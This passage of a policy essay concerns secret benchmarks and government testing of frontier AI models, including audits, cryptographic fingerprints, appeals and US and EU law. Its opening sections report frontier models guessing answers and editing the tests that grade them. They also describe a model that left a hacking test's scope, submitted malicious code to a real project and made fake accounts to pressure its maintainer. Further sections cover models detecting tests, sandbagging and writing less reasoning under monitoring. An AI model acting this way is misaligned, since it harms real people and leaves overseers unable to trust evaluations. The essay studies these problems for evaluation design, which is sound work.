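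Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. Every model that CAISI checked for guessing tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and some guessed in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. Some models edited the tests that would check their code, but this also failed because the scoring system restored the original tests before grading.

The UK's AISI found something similar in newer models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some of the hacking tests. More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI thinks this means that how a developer trains a model matters a great deal, which is mildly encouraging, since developers can change their training.

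Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models in AISI's study didn't consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

CAISI and AISI both rely on reading transcripts, the full records of what a model did. CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it built a tool that uses other language models to look for known kinds of cheating (CAISI, *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*). People then confirmed the successful cases. CAISI also recommends closing loopholes in the tasks, stating the rules clearly in the prompt, and agreeing on what models may use for each benchmark.

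AISI manually reviews transcripts for every capability result it publishes, and says that this slows its work. It also says that cheating can invalidate a test in the worst case, and that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation. A face recognition test needs no such review, because the software only returns a number for each pair of photographs.

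Restricting internet access is the most obvious fix, but it makes some tests less realistic. AISI used to give models internet access in hacking tests because real attackers have it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of one such test in 9 of 43 runs, and they affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

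AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. It had resumed most of its testing by October, with tighter controls on internet access and with staff or software monitoring the tests as they ran, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

An internet connection can also leak the secret questions. If a model searches for the wording of a question, the search engine receives that wording and may keep it. A holder that wants to allow searches could instead give the model a stored copy of part of the web, after checking that the copy contains no answers.

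### When the model suspects a test

Frontier models can recognise a test without special software like Volkswagen's. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as intended). 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

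Keeping questions secret doesn't stop a model from detecting that it is being tested, because it can recognise the kind of situation without having seen the question. A scenario may be suspiciously tidy, or offer an unusually easy chance to do something forbidden. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistencies in data or in the responses of simulated tools can also reveal a test. A new question written in the same style will have many of the same signs.

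The 96% figure means little without the share of real tasks in which the model doesn't suspect a test, just as a medical test's sensitivity means little without its specificity. If the model also suspected a test in 95% of real tasks, it would behave much the same in both settings, and test results would be a good guide to its behavior in real use. If it suspected a test in only 5% of real tasks, it could behave well in tests and badly in almost all real tasks.

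It also matters whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Anthropic tried to measure this in its audits of Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts showed signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.

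The 43% figure doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, and cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing little or nothing on this. The criticism seems fair, because a regulator would need to know both the direction and the size of the effect to correct a test result for it.

#### Tests of conduct and tests of skill

Tests of conduct suffer more than tests of skill when a model detects that it is being tested. Detecting the test doesn't help a model solve a mathematics problem that is too hard for it. But in a test of conduct, the right answer is often obvious. If the test offers a chance to steal a password, a model that detects the test can pass by leaving the password alone.

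Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it classifies as real use, and in none that it classifies as tests. If it classifies 96% of test scenarios as tests, testers will see misbehavior in only 0.4% of their scenarios. With 100 scenarios, they have a 67% chance of seeing none, and might then approve a model that misbehaves in 10% of real situations.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed AISI's July incident in simulation. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. A model that reasons this way could look worse in tests than in ordinary use. But Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people, so its belief in a simulation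 can't fully excuse what it did.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence, even if the model reasoned that nothing was real. This is sensible, because the people in the original test were real and the model was wrong to think they weren't. Good conduct deserves less weight when the model suspected a test, since it might have behaved differently if it hadn't.

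Even with the transcripts, it can be hard to tell whether a model behaved well because of its training or because it recognized the test. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when testers put them in the same situation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of the test.

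Testers could check whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test by running each scenario in two versions, one with the telltale signs of a test and one with as few as possible. This would be better than comparing the runs in which the model suspected a test with those in which it didn't. At a 96% recognition rate, 1,000 runs would yield only about 40 without any sign of suspicion, and those 40 would probably come from the most realistic scenarios, which may differ from the others in other ways too.

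Both methods depend partly on what the model writes in its reasoning, which is becoming less dependable. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less of their reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

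#### Deliberate underperformance

Tests of skill are not entirely reliable, because a model can score below its ability, which AI researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging would make little sense in a medical test, where a low score keeps the product off the market, but a low score is reassuring when a government tests whether a model can help with hacking or dangerous chemistry.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems in such a test, but deliberately fails half of those whenever it suspects a test, which is 96% of the time. Its measured score will be

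60% × (1 − 0.96 × 0.5) ≈ 31%

If the government had set 50% as the level that requires extra safeguards, the model would appear to be well below it. Increasing the test to 1,000 questions would narrow the margin of error to about three points, but the estimate would still be wrong, at around 31%.

There is evidence that models can deliberately underperform on tests, but less about how often they do. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, says that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, and that AISI had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. AISI's report dates from December 2025 and covers much weaker models than today's, so it offers little reassurance about current ones. That month, AISI also published a study of ten methods for detecting underperformance.

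Testers can check for sandbagging by mixing dangerous problems with harmless ones that need the same skills. If a model solves 60% of the harmless problems and 31% of the dangerous ones, it may be sandbagging, but it may also be refusing some of the problems, or the dangerous ones may be harder. Testers can rule out open refusals by reading the answers, and can estimate the difficulty by giving both kinds of problem to human experts.

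### What the questions represent

Unlike a medical product, a frontier model has no stated group of intended users for the test cases to represent. The same model may write software for a bank and help a child with homework, and other companies build it into products that its developer knows little about.

A holder could use a random sample of real requests, but the test would mostly measure everyday use. If one request in 100,000 seeks help with a serious crime, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including at least one. The holder would have to add more of these requests, as medical testers add cases of rare diseases. But medical testers can use the disease's known frequency to work out what their results mean for a clinic. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often people will ask next year's model for something dangerous, partly because they may ask more often once models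 can help.

Without a defined population of tasks, it is also unclear what a confidence interval refers to. If a model always solves the same 60 of 100 questions, there is no uncertainty about its score on those questions. But if they are a random sample from a larger pool, the 95% interval for its score on the whole pool runs from 50% to 69%. A private test such as CAISI's PortBench wasn't drawn at random from all the programming tasks that people give to models, so neither the score nor the interval shows how well a model will do on those tasks. According to NIST's summary, its report AI 800-3 recommends that evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing their results. Doing so should at least make such assumptions visible.

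A holder can avoid much of this difficulty by testing an application with a stated purpose. NIST tried this in a pilot called ARIA. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes three scenarios, named TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder, and seven applications from five organisations. Each application was a language model that its developer had adapted to a scenario.

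The pilot had three levels of testing. In model testing, NIST checked whether an application could do what its developer claimed. In red teaming, people tried to make it fail. In field testing, according to NIST, people used it normally in conditions meant to resemble real life. The scenarios were far less risky than diagnosing a disease, but the method was close to that of a medical device test because NIST decided what the application was for before measuring how well it worked.

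Testing applications one at a time won't cover everything that a general-purpose model can do. But a holder can still support some narrower claims about the model itself:

| Claim | What the holder needs | What could still make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a certain task | One success, with a transcript that reviewers have checked | Cheating that the reviewers missed |
| The model failed at a task with certain tools and a certain budget | A serious effort to get its best performance | Underperformance, or better tools after the test |
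| The model refuses 99% of certain kinds of malicious request | Secret requests with varied wording | Test recognition, or wording that the testers didn't think of |
| An application gives the right answer in 95% of cases of a certain kind | A random sample of cases from that use | A change in the model or in how people use it |

A secret test can show that a model is dangerous more convincingly than it can show that a model is safe, which is a problem for regulators because their certificates are supposed to indicate safety. If a model breaks into a simulated network and the transcript shows no cheating, it has the skill to do so, whatever it suspected about the test. If it fails, it may lack the skill, but it may also have held back or needed better tools.

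Claims about refusals can be useful if the holder defines the requests narrowly. The prompts that Singapore's institute used in the Google pilot covered harmful content in one country's context, so a good result would be evidence about that content in that country, but little evidence about hacking or other countries. A certificate should also list the safeguards that were on during testing, because AISI and CAISI often test models with safeguards removed, while the public uses them with safeguards on.

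## Who checks the holder of a secret test

When a developer fails a secret test, neither the developer nor the buyers who see the score can investigate it. They can't tell from the score whether the holder used faulty cases, favoured a competitor, gave in to political pressure or employed someone who sold the answers.

Errors are probably the most common of these problems, since even careful holders make them. A setup mistake gave models extra access to AISI's hardest simulated network, and CAISI found that a configuration file in one of its hacking tests contained an answer. Outsiders know about both errors only because the testers disclosed them.

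A secret test can favor a company without anyone intending it. Airdoc worked with NIFDC on the database that NIFDC then used to test Airdoc's product. A company can also benefit by chance if the people who labeled its training data had the same labeling habits as those who labeled the holder's test set.

Political pressure has been a concern at the FDA too. In April 2022, GAO, which audits US federal agencies for Congress, recommended that health agencies set up procedures for reporting and addressing allegations of political interference. Experts told GAO that influence becomes inappropriate when it distorts or misuses the science behind a decision. By that standard, an elected official could decide which dangers a test covers but not what score a product gets.

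A holder can look for insider leaks by dividing the cases at random between two teams and letting nobody see both halves. If one half leaks to a developer, the developer's product should do much better on that half than on the other. If a product is right on 95% of one team's 500 cases and 85% of the other team's 500, the gap is more than five standard errors, which is far too large to be chance.

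### The unpublished US framework

The US government's framework for testing frontier models has raised most of these concerns. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, instructs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability (Reddy, 2026, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). Developers can then ask whether an unreleased model qualifies as a "covered frontier model".

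The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard for early government access to AI models and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). If a model meets the standard, the government asks for access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

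Formally, the test can't keep a model off the market. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* quotes a clause under which nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have required preclearance unless an existing statute allowed it or Congress passed a new one.

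The government restricted two models within weeks anyway. It banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that pressure from the administration had led it to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the voluntary programme had become a compulsory approval system in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in August. But both restrictions came before the framework was complete. They show that the government was willing to limit releases, but not that it uses scores on the classified benchmark to decide when to do so.

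#### The fight over the documents

The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework that month under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

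Later in September the government released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all the substance blacked out. Protect Democracy and the government also struck an agreement that month, according to The Information, but the government declined to produce the key documents on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of what it withheld:

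| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security; cybersecurity law; internal deliberation and legal advice |
| Draft executive order, 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; cybersecurity law; commercial confidentiality |

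The earliest message is dated the day before OpenAI confirmed the limits on GPT-5.6. So officials were already approving individual customers five weeks before they finished the framework.

In its letter, the government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and that the lists of partners come from confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims. The national security exemption covers only classified information. But in August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. The government may have classified some or all of the framework since, or the report may have been wrong.

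#### Which parts need to be secret

Regulators have good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Its tasks could show attackers which methods the government fears most, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it.

This reasoning doesn't apply to rules about who decides, how long a review takes or how a company can object. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some basic facts that outsiders still don't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Knowing whether such sharing is allowed would matter a great deal to Britain's AISI and wouldn't help any model pass the test.

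Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that such secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and leads to avoidable mistakes. She is an advocate for one side, and the documents that could show whether she is right are among those withheld. But her point about mistakes holds even if every official acts in good faith.

Secrecy also gives companies that have read the rules an advantage, even if the test is fair, because they can plan their releases around them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, according to Constantin, while the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its August preview. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter from more than 25 groups on the left and right asking for publication.

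#### Limits on CAISI's reports

Gil (2026), in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI, the government's main testing centre, in June to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. The stated background was growing concern that models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share results with other agencies.

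The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and a White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the pause in her comment to the paper. If officials ordered a pause, it was only partial, because CAISI published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. Both are Chinese models, though, so CAISI may not have been free to report on American ones.

By November CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), a version of the same Associated Press story, adds that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. These changes make published results more important, because outsiders could use them to check whether the centre treats American and foreign developers alike. They don't show that anyone has altered a result.

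### Publishing methods and sample cases

A holder can keep a test's cases secret and still publish almost everything else about it, including the definitions, how it chose the cases, how it scores them, the pass mark and any ties to developers. NIST publishes much of this for its face recognition tests. CAISI has published far less about PortBench.

Sample cases reveal problems that can be missing from a description, such as an ambiguous question, but not if the holder picks the best cases. The holder should draw them at random, ideally using numbers chosen by an outsider. If 5% of the cases in a large set are faulty, a random sample of 30 has a 79% chance of including at least one faulty case, and a sample of 59 has a 95% chance.

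The holder has to replace any cases it publishes, so publishing a sample of 59 from a set of 1,000 means replacing about 6% of the set. Some cases are too dangerous to publish. The holder of a test on biological weapons could instead publish harmless questions by the same writers, but these wouldn't show whether the dangerous ones contain errors.

### Publishing a fingerprint before the test

A holder that publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its test set in advance can't change the set afterwards without getting caught. The fingerprint should also cover the scoring program and the pass mark, because raising the mark from 80% to 82% after seeing a score would be as damaging as changing the cases.

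A simple fingerprint can reveal a short answer key. Ten yes/no answers have only 1,024 possible combinations, so anyone could calculate the fingerprint of each one and look for a match. The holder can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before calculating the fingerprint and keeping the string secret.

A slightly more elaborate method, called a Merkle tree, lets the holder prove that one disputed case was in the set without revealing the rest:

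1. The holder adds a different random string to each case and calculates a fingerprint for each.
2. It joins the fingerprints in pairs, calculates a new fingerprint for each pair, and repeats this until only one is left. It publishes that one.
3. In a dispute, it shows an arbitrator the case, its random string and one neighbouring fingerprint from each level of the tree.
4. The arbitrator recalculates the final fingerprint and compares it with the published one.

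With 1,024 cases, the arbitrator needs only ten neighbouring fingerprints and never sees the other 1,023 cases.

A valid fingerprint doesn't show that the test is good, since a set full of wrong labels can have one too. A dishonest holder could also publish fingerprints of several sets and later reveal only the one that gave the result it wanted. Every holder should therefore number its fingerprints and account for each one.

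### Letting auditors see the cases

An outside auditor can find errors that a fingerprint doesn't reveal. The auditor could relabel a random sample without seeing the original answers, rerun some products, and check who has had access to the files. It could also compare how the holder treated different developers, for example whether one company got a second attempt after a crash and another didn't.

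For the classified benchmark, the Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

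These centres would be independent of the developers but less independent of the government. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would designate the assessors, and the NSA, whose standard they would be checking, is part of that department. An assessor that answered to Congress or a court would better guard against political pressure, but might take longer to set up.

Every auditor is another person who could leak the cases. The holder can reduce this risk by having auditors work on its premises and take no copies, as NIFDC did with its labellers.

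### Releasing retired cases

A holder can usually publish a case it no longer uses. If CAISI released old PortBench tasks, DeepSeek could run V4 on them and look into its low score. A fingerprint made before the test would prove the tasks were the original ones.

This check comes late. A medical holder that replaces a fifth of its cases each year would release each case after five years, and a developer that failed unfairly may have gone out of business by then. Frontier tests can become too easy within months, so their holders could release cases sooner. But a biology question doesn't become safe to publish just because models can answer it, and the holder also needs to keep some cases secret to link old and new versions of the test.

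### Contesting a failure

A developer that has just failed the test needs a quicker remedy. It could ask for an independent panel to review the labels or for a retest on new cases, neither of which requires the developer to see the cases.

Suppose a regulator requires 80% sensitivity, and a product finds 156 of the 200 cases labelled as diseased, or 78%. A panel reviews the 44 misses and decides that six of those patients were healthy. The sensitivity rises to 156 of 194, or 80.4%, and the product passes.

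Reviewing only the cases the product missed is unfair to patients, because it could only help the product. If the panel also reviewed the 156 cases the product found, and decided that five of those patients were healthy, the sensitivity would be 151 of 189, or 79.9%, and the product would still fail. The panel should therefore review hits and misses together, without knowing which are which. It should also look for diseased patients among the cases labelled healthy.

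Testing on new cases avoids arguments about individual labels, but gives a poor product another chance to pass by luck. The table compares two ways of judging an appeal on 200 new diseased cases, for a product that should fail and one that should pass. The figures are approximate chances of eventually passing if every developer that fails appeals once.

| Rule | True sensitivity 78% | True sensitivity 83% |
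|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 28% | 89% |
| Appeal judged on the new cases alone | 48% | 99% |
| Appeal judged on old and new cases together | 33% | 97% |

Combining the results seems the better rule because it corrects most of the unfair failures and lets through only a few more poor products. But if the panel finds the first set was faulty, the regulator should discard that result and use only the new cases.

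When a product fails, the holder also has to give the developer a reason. A reason such as "sensitivity was too low for small lesions" would let the developer decide whether to appeal and would reveal little about individual cases. A list of the cases the product missed would settle more disputes, but it would make those cases useless for later tests.

### What the law lets testers do

These safeguards are voluntary unless a law requires them, and the law varies greatly. At one extreme are private assurance laboratories, which would test health-AI products before developers apply for approval. Shah, Halamka and colleagues proposed a national network of them in *JAMA* in 2023. In 2024, some Republican members of Congress objected that large technology companies in the coalition promoting the idea could influence how the laboratories judged their smaller competitors.

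The FDA could not have settled that dispute by supervising the laboratories. Troy Tazbaz, then director of its Digital Health Center of Excellence, said the agency lacked the authority to regulate them, according to Medtech Insight's *AI Assurance Lab Concept Leaves Potential Regulatory Gap*. The FDA can still question a laboratory's report when a developer submits it. But it would struggle to detect a laboratory that favoured its founders' products, because each application contains results for only one product.

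#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 gives testers much clearer powers. Many medical devices and some other high-risk products need approval from a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess them. As adopted, the Act entitles that body to full access to the developer's training and test data where it needs this. The body can require more tests, and it must carry out suitable tests itself if the developer's don't satisfy it.

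The Act doesn't require a secret test set, but that last duty allows one. A notified body can also get access to the trained model if other methods have failed. The Act requires a procedure for appealing the body's decisions. The published parts of the US framework don't include one.

These rules were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, and to separate high-risk uses such as biometric identification from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delays that could last until August 2028 for medical devices and December 2027 for the separate uses.

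General-purpose models come under different rules. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model's source code or to the model through an online interface. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine developers of these models began on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

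#### Explosives detectors

US certification of explosives detectors shows that a binding test can use a secret standard. Machines that scan checked bags must detect the types and amounts of explosive that could bring down an airliner, but the exact requirements are classified. The government tests the machines at its Transportation Security Laboratory in New Jersey. The law is public, and it requires officials to base certification on tests whose protocols they developed in consultation with outside scientists.

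Manufacturers need data on the explosives to write detection software, so not everything can be kept from them. GAO's July 2011 report *Aviation Security* describes how hard it is to collect this data when some of the explosives are dangerous to handle. The report also found that some airport machines still met only the 1998 requirements, although the government had tightened the requirements in 2005 and 2010.

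GAO published that finding without revealing what the machines could or couldn't detect. An auditor could do the same for the classified AI benchmark, for example by reporting how many of its tasks had errors. The comparison is limited because a bag scanner has one task and is bought mainly by the government, while a frontier model has many uses and millions of customers.

#### Three proposals in Congress

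Three proposals in Congress, none of them law as of 4 December 2026, would give government tests of frontier models a basis in statute. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on approval, as it would require developers to get permission before releasing an advanced model. An error in a secret test could then keep a sound model off the market, so the developer would need a way to appeal. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Without a published standard, a developer might find it harder to show that its model was wrongly blocked.

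The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could watch how a company handles secret questions, which an outside tester can't do. But they might become less independent after working beside the company's staff for years, so someone would have to check them too. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.
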